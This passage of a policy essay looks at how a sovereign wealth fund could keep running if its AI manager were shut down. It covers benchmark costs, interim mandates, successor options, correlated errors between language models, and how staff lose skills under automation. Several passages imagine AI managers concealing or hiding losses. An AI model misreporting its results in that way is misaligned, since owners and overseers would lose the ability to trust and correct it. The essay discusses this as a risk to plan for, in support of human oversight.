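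Døskeland and Sjuve assume that an index portfolio earns enough from lending securities to cover its costs. Norges Bank assumes that such a portfolio would have higher costs, and concludes that its own management returned 0.24 percentage points a year more than a passive strategy after costs, over roughly the same period. Norges Bank's comparison seems closer to a fallback team's position, since the team would also have to pay for staff, systems and trading. If the fund gave up 0.24 percentage points a year, holding the benchmark for six months would cost about NOK 26 billion.

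An owner presumably hands its fund to an AI manager because it expects better results than these. If the AI manager beat the benchmark by 1 percentage point a year, six months without it would cost about 0.5 per cent of the fund, or $500 million for a $100 billion fund and NOK 106 billion for Norway's. The table shows the cost to Norway's fund of NOK 21,268 billion under different assumptions, ignoring compounding.

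| AI manager's gain over the benchmark | Cost of 3 months without it | Cost of 6 months | Cost of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 points a year | NOK 10 billion | NOK 20 billion | NOK 81 billion |
| 1 point a year | NOK 53 billion | NOK 106 billion | NOK 425 billion |
| 3 points a year | NOK 160 billion | NOK 319 billion | NOK 1,276 billion |

People have achieved about one extra point a year. Norway has a second, smaller fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway, which invests in Norway and its Nordic neighbours. It has beaten its benchmark by 0.99 points a year since 2007, and European Pensions' *Folketrygdfondet's invested capital rises to NOK 429bn* puts the accumulated gain at NOK 69 billion, more than 16 per cent of the fund. The larger fund is about 50 times its size, which makes the same percentage harder to earn. Døskeland and Sjuve point out that beating the market is a zero-sum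 game before costs, so whatever one investor gains over the average, others lose. An extra point on Norway's large fund would mean taking some NOK 213 billion a year from other investors, many of whom will have good AI systems of their own.

Even so, if the AI manager did beat the benchmark by 3 points a year, holding the benchmark for six months would cost 1.5 per cent of the fund, and holding it for two years would cost 6 per cent. The better the AI manager performed, therefore, the more reluctant the owner would be to use its right to replace the manager. Hiring a larger team to run a more sophisticated interim portfolio would recover little of that loss. The owner would do better to spend the money on shortening the interim, for instance by having a successor approved in advance.

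All of these sums are small beside ordinary market movements. NBIM expects the fund's value to move by more than NOK 2,300 billion in one year out of three, and in its worst published scenario, where the world economy splits into blocs, the fund loses 37 per cent. Holding the benchmark offers no protection against such a loss. A new team taking over in a falling market will feel pressure to sell shares, and the interim mandate should not leave that decision to the team. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance calls the share of equities the decision that most strongly determines expected return and risk, and attributes about 97 per cent of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark. The owner has already set the share of equities, and that decision stays in force when the AI manager stops.

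### Which active management is worth keeping

NBIM's figures also help identify what a small team might keep. Market exposure contributed the most to the fund's extra return, with very little risk. Measured on its own at the end of 2025, it had a tracking error of 4 basis points, against 16 for security selection and 31 for property. But most of the gain, 0.13 of the 0.18 points, came from skilful trading, such as choosing when to buy a share that is about to join the index. A team without experienced traders can't count on repeating that, and Norges Bank warns that results from these strategies can swing more widely in turbulent markets.

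The other 0.05 points came from securities lending. That is more than NOK 10 billion a year for Norway's fund, and many custodians will run a lending programme for a share of the income. Each loan comes with collateral that somebody has to manage, so the team could reasonably leave existing loans in place and make no new ones until it has the cash figures under control.

Outside managers are probably the best thing to keep. At the end of 2025, NBIM had 5 per cent of the fund with 103 outside organisations, mostly in emerging markets and smaller companies. Their share picks contributed 0.09 of the 0.14 percentage points that security selection added, or roughly NOK 15 billion a year after fees of about 0.02 points. These firms have their own analysts and traders, who would keep working after a shutdown if the fallback team left their contracts alone. NBIM ended 17 such mandates in 2025 and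 awarded 14, so the team would need someone able to dismiss a firm that got into difficulties, but it could postpone new appointments. An AI manager might well have dismissed the outside firms years earlier to save fees, so an owner that wants them as part of its reserve has to require them in the AI manager's mandate.

The ability to choose shares in-house is harder to preserve. NBIM's managers each follow a limited number of companies and build knowledge through years of meetings with executives. Their share choices added about 0.04 percentage points a year to the fund's return, too little to justify rebuilding that expertise in an emergency.

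The team should not try to time the market. Døskeland and Sjuve think an investor is very unlikely to have skill at timing whole asset classes. NBIM has been cautious about shares in recent years, and Norges Bank acknowledges that this reduced the fund's return.

For a fund like Norway's, a sensible plan would be to take no new positions for the first few days after a shutdown, move the listed holdings toward the benchmark over the following weeks, and leave the outside managers in place. The owner should put this plan in an interim mandate before appointing the AI manager, so that nobody has to negotiate it during a shutdown.

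### Assets that people cannot index

Norway's fund also has 1,389 investments in unlisted property and 13 in unlisted renewable energy, which together make up about 2 per cent of its value. A team cannot move these toward an index. The index company MSCI publishes one for property worldwide, but it uses valuations that other owners report, and Norges Bank notes that nobody can invest in it. The team also can't sell the buildings quickly, and buyers will offer less if they know it has to sell.

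The assets still have to be managed in the meantime. In 2025 the fund bought into two offshore wind projects under construction, one in Denmark and one in Germany. Someone has to make decisions about contractors, delays and further payments for projects like these, and find tenants for office buildings. Norges Bank says that owning property directly requires a local presence and expertise, which a team of index managers would not have.

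Valuations can also mislead a new team. Independent appraisers value NBIM's unlisted buildings every quarter, and their figures may lag behind the market. In 2022 the fund's listed property shares did badly while the appraised value of its buildings stayed stable. The buildings then returned minus 12.4 per cent in 2023. A fallback team that took over on 1 January 2023 would have appeared to lose about an eighth of the unlisted property portfolio in its first year, even though much of that loss had probably happened before it took over.

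Private assets also make it harder to judge the team. Unlisted property alone gave Norway's fund a tracking error of 19 basis points, so even a team that matched the benchmark perfectly in everything else would have deviated from it. Norges Bank has found that turbulence in listed markets can abruptly change the measured tracking error, and that it cannot quickly adjust its unlisted holdings in response. An interim mandate should therefore apply the tracking-error limit only to listed assets, since the team might otherwise have to sell shares because it cannot sell property quickly.

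The owner can limit the problem in advance by capping private assets. Norway caps unlisted property at 7 per cent of its fund and renewable energy at 2 per cent. The owner can also hire other firms to run these assets. Under a strategy that took effect in 2026, NBIM is delegating more of the daily management of its buildings and investing more through property funds. This costs more in fees, but the firms that collect the rent and repair the buildings would keep doing so after a shutdown.

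Few funds avoid private assets entirely. Even Nevada's simple fund had 12.5 per cent of its money in private markets in March 2026, and its 5.5 per cent in private property was far below its target of 10 per cent. If an AI manager had put 40 per cent of a fund into private companies, toll roads and farmland, the fallback team could index only the other 60 per cent, and it would need people who understood each kind of private asset.

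### A fund that owns most of an economy

Indexing works because other investors do the research. An index normally weights each company by the market value of its shares, and investors who study the company set that value when they trade. The index investor benefits from their work at almost no cost. On average, NBIM owns 1.5 per cent of the shares in the world's listed companies, and other investors own the rest.

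If a national fund owned 90 per cent of its country's power stations, railways, factories and farms, the remaining tenth would trade thinly, and a few small orders could move a whole company's share price. The fund's own purchases would move prices most. If the fund owned everything, there would be no share prices to copy and no benchmark to move toward, because an index of the country's companies would list only what the fund already held.

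Research on index funds suggests that prices become less informative well before that point. Døskeland and Sjuve cite findings that share prices reflect new information less efficiently at companies where passive investors own more of the shares. That evidence comes from stock markets where many active investors still trade, so it doesn't show how much of an economy a fund could own before prices stopped being useful.

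A fund that is the dominant owner in its home economy also has hardly anyone there to trade with. Norway's fund could move $10 billion from railways to power stations within weeks by selling shares in one and buying shares in the other. A dominant owner would need a buyer for $10 billion of railway, and there might be none at home. Unless it sold to foreigners, it could only use the railway's profits to build power stations, which would take years.

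Somebody therefore has to decide what gets built, and freezing spending to avoid the decision would be expensive. If the fund owned $500 billion of equipment and buildings that wore out at 5 per cent a year, it would have to replace $25 billion of them annually, or $100 million every working day, just to maintain what it had. A six-month freeze would leave $12.5 billion of replacements undone, which would later cause power cuts and slower trains.

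People would have to appoint boards and remove chief executives who failed. They would set each company's budget and choose which large projects to start or abandon. They would decide how to split profits between the treasury and the business, and whether to rescue or close a company that was losing money. Companies with the same owner also do business with each other, so people would have to settle what the power company charged the railway without a market price to guide them. Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna already has to make many of these decisions.

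Most decisions about the companies the fund owns can wait a while if those companies have their own human managers and boards. A railway, for example, can keep running trains after its shareholder loses its AI manager. For the first six months, the fallback team could extend expiring board terms, renew last year's budgets, pay for maintenance and projects already under way, and refer any large new project to ministers. Norges Bank has a similar rule in normal times, requiring its Executive Board to approve unlisted investments that are unusual or above a certain size. If the AI manager also ran the companies from day to day, however, each company would need its own fallback team.

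This job would call for engineers, industry specialists, company lawyers and former chief executives, but only a few traders. Their performance would be hard to measure because there is no benchmark here for the return given up during a shutdown. The owner would instead have to compare each company's costs and output with those of similar companies abroad.

A country can avoid this position, or at least make it less severe. NBIM may own no more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company outside the property sector, so other investors always hold most of them. A fund that has to own more could list a quarter of each large company on a stock exchange, preferably one with many foreign investors. The share price would be an imperfect measure, but it would give a fallback team an outside estimate of the company's value, and other shareholders would have their own reasons to object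 if the board performed badly.

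## Who could take over: the fund's own staff, outside managers or another AI system

Once an owner has settled on an interim portfolio, it has to decide whether the fund's own employees, outside investment firms or a second AI system would run it. The owner can compare them by asking how soon they could start, whether they could handle the whole fund, whether the cause of the shutdown would disable them too, whether the owner could direct them, and what they would cost while on standby. The answers in the table are the author's estimates.

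| Successor | Could start within | Could handle the whole fund | Same cause could disable it | Owner could direct it | Cost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Hours, if the custodian already accepts their instructions | Yes for a benchmark portfolio, no for a complex strategy | Unlikely, unless their software runs on the same AI | Yes, directly | Salaries every year |
| Outside managers | Days if they already run part of the fund, otherwise months | Large index firms could run the listed holdings | Possible, if they use the same AI supplier | By contract, alongside other clients | Low |
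| Second AI system | Minutes to days, if connected and tested | Probably | Likely with the same supplier, possible with another | Only if people can check what it does | Computing, licences and testing |
| Older AI model assisting staff | Hours, if already installed | No, but it would speed up the team | Less likely, if the fund holds its own copy | Yes, staff approve each action | Very low |

### The fund's own staff

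The fund's own staff are the natural choice for the first days after a shutdown. They know the payment dates, they answer to the owner, and no supplier can withdraw them.

The fund's own staff tend to become a weaker option as the AI manager improves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to check the work unaided. With a mediocre checker, the organisation caught 86.8 per cent of errors in normal times and 75 per cent when the checker first failed. With an excellent checker, it caught 99.3 per cent in normal times but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first failed, because it had stopped paying for staff to practise.

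These figures come from a numerical illustration, but a fund would face the same incentive. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it to save money. An owner that wants a human reserve therefore has to require one. In the illustration, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any outage raised the organisation's costs by about 15 per cent with the best checker and did not raise them with the weaker ones.

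Staff who have worked beside an AI manager for years may also have picked up its opinions. If the AI always described a certain bank as sound, the fallback team will probably think so too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, people's forecasts did not move significantly towards the models' answers once Spiro allowed for the actual outcomes. But the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and practised forecasters are probably harder to sway than most people.

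People's errors resembled those of language models even before ChatGPT was released. The two error patterns had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas, although five areas are too few to establish much. Language models learn from what people write, so a human team may make some of the same mistakes as an AI manager without having copied them.

### Whether outside managers could absorb the fund

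At the end of 2025, 103 outside organisations managed 5 per cent of Norway's fund under 111 mandates from NBIM. They held NOK 1,062 billion in total, or about NOK 10 billion each. To take over the rest of the fund, they would have to manage twenty times as much, or NOK 206 billion each.

The fund's outside managers could not take over the whole fund. They handle only shares for the fund, which also owns NOK 5,649 billion of bonds. Many specialise in a single emerging market, the smaller companies of one Asian country, or one industry. They have beaten the market after costs in 25 of the past 28 years, by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year, but that success depends partly on managing modest sums. A firm that owned 3 per cent of each company in its portfolio would own 60 per cent if it invested twenty times as much in the same companies.

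Large index firms can take on far more money. BlackRock (2026), an American asset manager, reported $15.3 trillion under management in June, after clients had added a net $868 billion in twelve months. A $100 billion fund would equal about six weeks of those inflows. Norway's $2.4 trillion fund would equal nearly three years of them, so the owner of a fund that size would do better to divide it among several firms.

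Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) shows that outside firms can run most of a very large fund. GPIF's *Overview of FY 2025* (2026) shows that the fund grew from 249.8 trillion yen to 293.6 trillion over that fiscal year. Its foreign shares were worth $423.6 billion in March 2025, according to *GPIF pins active equity overhaul on 'scientific' manager selection*. Active managers handled only 17.8 per cent of them, and the rest, about $348 billion, tracked an index. But GPIF has used outside firms in this way since 2006, whereas a fund whose AI manager was shut down would have to switch to them in weeks.

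The custodian could keep the securities while an index firm received authority to trade them, so the fund would not have to sell everything and buy it back. A transition manager could handle the holdings that did not fit the index. Preparation would take longer, because the firm would have to sign a contract, run checks on the fund as its client, get access to the custodian's systems and agree on a benchmark. Arranging this from scratch could easily take months.

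An owner can finish that work in advance by giving two or three index firms a small part of the fund to manage permanently. If they managed 10 per cent of a $100 billion fund and charged the 1.5 basis points that GPIF pays its managers and custodians, they would cost $1.5 million a year. A fund smaller than GPIF might pay a higher rate, but the firms would do useful work for the fee.

Outside managers also have other clients, who may all need help in the same week, so the contract should reserve capacity and name the people who would do the work. The fund would still need some staff of its own, as even GPIF does with its 187 employees. They would have to give the firms instructions, meet margin calls on contracts the AI manager had left behind, and look after private assets.

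### Outside managers' dependence on the same AI suppliers

An outside manager is of little use as a reserve if the shutdown stops it too, which could happen if it relies on the same AI model or cloud provider as the fund. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms, along with AI vendors and regulators. Of the firms, 76 per cent used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent used Google's and 35 per cent used Anthropic's. The top three cloud providers, which rent out the computers that such models run on, served more than 80 per cent.

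These figures show how widely firms use the models, not how many would stop working without them. Most of the common uses were in the back office. Only 14 per cent of firms considered AI transformational to their strategy, and only 23 per cent had moved beyond pilots with AI agents. If a supplier withdrew its models today, an index firm would probably slow down but keep trading.

That will become less true as firms hand over more of their work to AI. By the time a country trusts an AI system with its national fund, many private asset managers will presumably have done the same, some with the same supplier. An owner should therefore ask each firm to show, every year or two, that it can run the mandate without its main AI supplier.

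In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported that a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips and cloud computing, and that the market for large models also tends towards concentration. In Britain, outside suppliers provided 33 per cent of financial firms' AI applications in 2024, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. The Board found little sign that authorities were examining in depth whether firms could replace a supplier.

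The Board also cited a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests some investors already traded differently when the tool was unavailable. But the Board saw little empirical evidence that shared AI models had made markets move together.

In June 2026 a group of specialists from banks and technology firms met under the Bank of England and the FCA. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe how trouble could spread between firms within minutes after a supplier's outage, while shared errors could spread slowly and stay hidden until somebody compared several firms. A fund would notice an outage at once, but it might not notice that an outside manager it hired was making the same error as its old AI manager.

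Britain has legal powers to supervise suppliers that its financial system depends on, but as of April 2026 it had not applied them to the big AI and cloud companies. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that a Treasury minister expected the first decisions within the year. Even with such supervision, a fund would need its own plan for an outage.

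### The case for a second AI system

A second AI system has strong advantages over people. It could receive the same prices and holdings as the AI manager every day and record the trades it would have made, so it could take over within minutes. It would not lose skill while waiting or resign out of boredom. It could probably also run a complex strategy that the fallback team would have to abandon, so the fund would keep most of the return it would lose by holding the benchmark.

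Running two systems side by side could also reveal problems early. If the second system valued a private company at half the AI manager's figure, the gap would be a reason to investigate. The owner could also let the second system run a fifth of the fund, which would test it with real money and build a record of its results.

Whatever stopped the first AI system may also stop its AI replacement. The June 2026 withdrawal covered two models from one company, and a broader order could cover every advanced model from one country. An owner can reduce this risk by choosing a supplier in another country or, better, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A fund that keeps such a model on its own computers can keep using it after the supplier withdraws it, although a government could still make its use illegal.

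A shared flaw is harder to avoid. Suppose 2 per cent of AI managers have a fault serious enough to justify a shutdown. If faults were independent, the replacement system would also be faulty in one shutdown out of fifty, but if half of all faults were common to both systems, it would be faulty in one out of two. Nobody has measured how many faults AI managers share, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes.

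### How often different models make the same mistakes

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, on questions from ten benchmarks. They measured how often each pair chose the same wrong answer, adjusting for chance and for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means the maximum possible. The least diverse pairs averaged 0.167 and the most diverse 0.086, so choosing a very different model was associated with about half as much shared failure, though some remained.

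The researchers measured diversity by compressing the models' answers to open-ended questions, as a computer does to make a zip file, and treated two models as similar if their answers compressed well together. Comparing the meaning of the answers was far less useful, with average scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. An owner choosing a spare could therefore read quite different views in two AI systems' reports and learn almost nothing about whether the systems would fail together.

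Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A majority vote may therefore reject a correct answer that one of the systems gave, so disagreement between AI systems is most useful to a fund that employs someone able to judge which answer is right.

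Better AI models may be more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were substantially more common among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. This is a problem for an owner, who will want the second system to be as good as the first.

Forecasting is closer to a fund manager's work than answering law questions is. Spiro asked three models that are now several generations old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of r leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of the error variance, a measure of how widely errors spread. Averaging therefore removes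 15 per cent of the variance when the correlation is 0.77 and 53 per cent when it is 0.2, the middle of the human range.

Spiro's figure probably overstates how alike the models are. The study calculates an error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from the forecast. A forecaster who answered 50 per cent to everything and another who answered 60 per cent would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even though they disagreed on every question. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison with humans is only rough.

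Calculation tasks gave lower figures. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 problems and compared which ones each model got right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others. The highest correlation, 0.65, was between the American model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. Buying the second system from another country might protect a fund against a government order, but not necessarily against a shared mistake.

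None of these experiments involved managing money. Multiple-choice tests give every model the same few wrong answers to choose from, so two models are more likely to make the same mistake by chance than when choosing among thousands of securities. Tieman and Markou tested models on their own, but an AI manager would also have instructions, memory and trading tools, which could make it differ more from a rival. We can also learn little from ordinary mistakes about whether two systems would both hide losses, for example. Still, the experiments make it unreasonable to assume that AI managers from different suppliers would be independent of each other.

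An owner who knows what went wrong can test the second system for that fault. If the AI manager had been overvaluing toll roads, staff could give the second system fifty toll roads with known sale prices and compare its valuations with those prices. People would have to run the fund during the test, which might take a week or two. If nobody knows the cause, there is no specific fault to test for, and the second system should not take over until somebody finds the cause.

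### An older or narrower model as a tool for staff

A fallback team could use an older or smaller AI model for routine work while people made every decision. The Financial Stability Board points out that small language models need much less data and computing power than large ones. A fund could probably run one on its own premises without great expense, and no supplier could turn it off.

Such a model would be most useful for work that people can check quickly. Norway's fund has investments in 68 countries, so the team would receive notices of takeovers and share sales in many languages. The model could translate the notices and list their deadlines. It could also match brokers' messages to the custodian's records and draft payment instructions for two people to approve. Ordinary software is better for the arithmetic because it gives the same answer every time.

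The team should not ask an older model from the same developer whether the AI manager's investments were sound. The older model may well have the same fault that caused the shutdown, and its agreement would falsely reassure everyone. The team also has to be able to meet the most urgent deadlines without this model, because a court or government might stop the fund from using any AI.

### When the human reserve can be small

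One view is that a diverse set of AI systems makes a human reserve unnecessary. People make mistakes too, and a small team facing thousands of unfamiliar positions might do more damage than a second AI system that shares a few of the first one's flaws. Members of the Bank of England's consortium observed that keeping a person in the loop is not always practical. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a non-binding consultation paper, suggests that a firm's plan for losing an AI supplier might include another supplier or the ability to continue the service manually.

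The opposing view is that people must remain the last resort, because only they can take over when the owner no longer trusts AI systems or is no longer allowed to use them. Financial firms share some of this concern. In the Cambridge survey, 60 per cent of traditional financial institutions worried about the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting", compared with 42 per cent of regulators.

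A second AI system can greatly shorten the time people have to run the fund, but it cannot safely remove the need for them. Someone has to decide whether the second system is fit to start, without relying on the system's own assessment of itself. Until it starts, which could take a day or a month, people also have to make the fund's payments.

A second AI system would weaken the financial argument for a large human team. In the earlier rough test, a human reserve was worth one basis point of the fund a year. If a second system could safely take over almost at once in three out of four shutdowns, the reserve would be worth a quarter of that, or about NOK 530 million a year for Norway and $2.3 million for Alaska. That estimate is probably too low, because the shutdowns that disable both systems are likely to be the most damaging. If people saved twice as much in those cases, the reserve would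 be worth half a basis point a year.

The human reserve can reasonably be small if the fund mostly holds listed shares and bonds, its AI manager stays fairly close to the benchmark, and index firms already run part of the portfolio. The case for a small reserve is stronger if a second AI system from an unrelated supplier is running on the fund's own computers and has managed real money. The team then needs people who can handle payments, supervise the outside firms and test the second system, but not many who can choose investments.

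A fund needs a bigger team if it has large private holdings or owns much of its home economy, because index firms cannot take over those assets. It also needs a bigger team if its strategy is too complex to unwind quickly. The owner should also keep more people if every capable AI supplier is subject to the same foreign government, or if the fund's outside managers cannot operate without those suppliers.

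The fund needs its largest reserve of people for a general loss of confidence in AI management. Investigators might discover that AI managers from several suppliers had been concealing losses, or parliament might ban AI systems from controlling public money. The fund could then use neither the second AI system nor any outside firm that had handed its own decisions to AI. People might have to run the fund for years, so the fallback team would need enough experienced members to hold the interim portfolio while training newcomers. Other funds would be trying to hire the same traders and analysts at the same time, so an owner could count only on the people it already employed or had under contract.

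## How quickly people lose skills that an automated system has taken over

A fund's existing staff may no longer be able to do the work when the AI manager stops. A trader who rebalanced a portfolio for ten years and then spent six reading an AI manager's reports still looks experienced on a staff list but may be unable to place the orders tomorrow. The closest evidence comes from accountants, doctors, pilots and students who worked with automation and then had to manage without it. Some did much worse, and others showed no measurable loss.

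### Three reasons why capable people may fail after a shutdown

Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability through lack of use. A member of the fallback team might have forgotten how to calculate the size of a currency hedge. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it usually works. Staff might have approved the AI manager's toll road valuations for years without opening the calculations. Even skilled, careful people can be unaware of the current situation because they have not been following it. A trader back from a year's leave would not know which orders were open or why the fund had sold half its Brazilian bonds.

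Staff who are out of date, complacent or out of practice need different remedies. A good briefing can bring someone up to date in a day or two. Complacency does most of its damage before the shutdown, while errors build up unnoticed in the accounts, and staff become much less complacent once there is no AI manager to trust. Lost skill probably takes longest to repair, because people have to practise. A fund that confuses these problems might buy a dashboard to keep its staff informed when they need practice at carrying out trades.

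In 1983 the psychologist Bainbridge argued, in Gan and Gan's summary, that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions. The better the automation works, the less practice people get, and the job they eventually have to take over is harder than the one they used to do. An AI manager would run the fund in quiet years, and people might have to take over in a crash or a scandal.

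Telling staff to stay alert probably won't prevent complacency. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised by Gan and Gan, found that people using an imperfect automated aid miss problems it fails to flag and follow its incorrect advice. Experts did this too, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

### The accountants who could no longer do their own work

The case closest to a fund's situation is a Finnish accounting firm of nearly 1,000 employees that stopped using a piece of accounting software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described what happened in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), then returned to the case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The second paper added more interviews, for a total of 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the software's supplier and one at a national association of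 accounting firms.

The software handled fixed assets, which are things a company owns for years, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its life, a process called depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return. If nobody tracks the difference, it grows every year and becomes very hard to trace. The rules change often and come with little guidance on how to apply them, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

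The firm bought the software in 2008 because the manual work took so much time. Accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the software did the rest, including filling in forms identical to the tax office's and supplying answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The firm used it for seven years according to the later paper, or more than ten according to the earlier one, and the accountants found it almost faultless.

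The firm did take some precautions. It made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and teaching the others, and the software included a function that explained its calculations. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One of them recalled losing interest during training sessions because the software would handle any new rule anyway. They were legally responsible for the tax reports, yet they began sending them without checking them. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the software had suggested.

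In 2015 senior managers decided to put all the firm's accounting on one system. They dropped the old software, which still worked, only to simplify their technology. They did not realise how much it did, and the accountants could not tell them because nobody remembered all its steps. The software had automatically allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures. One accountant recalled that people had dismissed this function as a "luxury feature" and left it out of the new system. The colleague responsible for training the others was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

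Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. The firm found that nobody had allocated the differences for two years. Its accountants couldn't fix the problem, so it had to hire consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the figures back with a spreadsheet. One client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers. When the head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report had come from, the accountant could only say the software's report.

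The accountants then had to relearn the work. They could still open old client files in the discontinued software, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had reached its results. They read the law and the software manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and solved example cases in workshops. The firm sent them to chamber of commerce courses, this time with compulsory attendance, and had them write manuals for future staff. One accountant, who had handled fixed assets as a side task, now spent most of her time on them. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

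This shutdown took place under fairly favorable conditions, since managers chose the date, the old files stayed readable, and the supplier was willing to help for a fee. A fund that shut down its AI manager because it distrusted the supplier could not sensibly rely on that supplier for help. The firm had also kept most of its other accounting skills and had to relearn only one kind of work, whereas an AI manager would have taken over nearly all of the fund's work.

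The firm later looked for ways to automate the more repetitive steps again, while expecting its accountants to understand the whole task. Their manager valued the knowledge they had recovered but said profit margins were so thin that automation was still the right choice. After a shutdown, a fund's owner would face the same pressure to automate again once people had started to forget it.

### Why the accounting firm did not notice the loss

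An accountant can make a difficult task easier by learning it well, which takes months, or by leaving it to software, which helps at once. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how accountants who came to rely on software paid less attention to the work, so their skills slowly declined. The work would then have been harder to do by hand, which gave them even more reason to leave it to the software.

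Managers added to the problem. The software saved time and produced correct reports, so they saw no reason to make training compulsory or to test anyone. The accountants therefore paid even less attention, and since the reports remained correct, nobody saw a warning sign. In *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating impact on businesses* (Athow, 2025), Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, describes the system as "too perfect" for anyone to treat the loss of skills as urgent.

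A fund whose AI manager earns good returns could easily fall into the same pattern. Because skill itself is hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching whether people follow what the system is doing, keep up with changes in their field, and really check the system's output. As a simple first check, an owner could ask an employee to explain one figure in last month's report without consulting the AI manager.

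The case shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often or how fast. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived or after it left, so the evidence is what people remembered. Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves. One accountant had never done the work manually before the software arrived, so she had little skill to lose. The researchers say they cannot tell exactly when the skills faded.

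They also found the case by accident, when an accountant mentioned the discontinued software during interviews about something else. Penttinen told Athow that companies rarely share failures of this kind, so other cases may have gone unreported. But the researchers also chose this firm because its staff had lost their skills, and a firm that dropped its software without trouble would have attracted no attention. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, found a similar gap in the evidence about Amazon, which abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding it biased against women. No independently verified account describes how the tool's scores had affected the judgment of Amazon's recruiters.

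Research on other office software is mixed. The 2018 paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cites studies in which auditors who had long relied on decision software knew less about their subject, and another in which company-wide planning software caused no loss of skill. It also cites a proposal that workers replace knowledge of the task with knowledge of the system. That would work well in most offices, but at a fund it could produce staff who are expert at questioning the AI manager and of little help when it stops.

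### What happened when doctors worked without AI

Measurements from medicine are better, because doctors repeat the same task thousands of times. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. Newer equipment includes AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

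Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for an average of nearly 28 years.

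Taken at face value, the result means that experienced people performed a fifth worse after three months of using AI for about half their work. But the study was observational, and the centres also became busier during it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for everything that might differ between the two groups.

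Three other results make it less likely that lost skill alone caused the decline. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Forgetting how to work unaided would not explain this, but different patients or a faster pace could. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest declines, and the researchers acknowledge that an unusually good first period could produce this pattern. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

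Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues think that regular use of AI may have made them less motivated and less focused when it was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors who expected AI support became worse at detecting breast cancer on X-rays. If that is the explanation, the Polish doctors' problem was closer to complacency than to skill decay, and they might recover quickly once they knew the AI was gone for good.

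A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 gives some support to that view. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth (polyp) of 5 millimetres or more.

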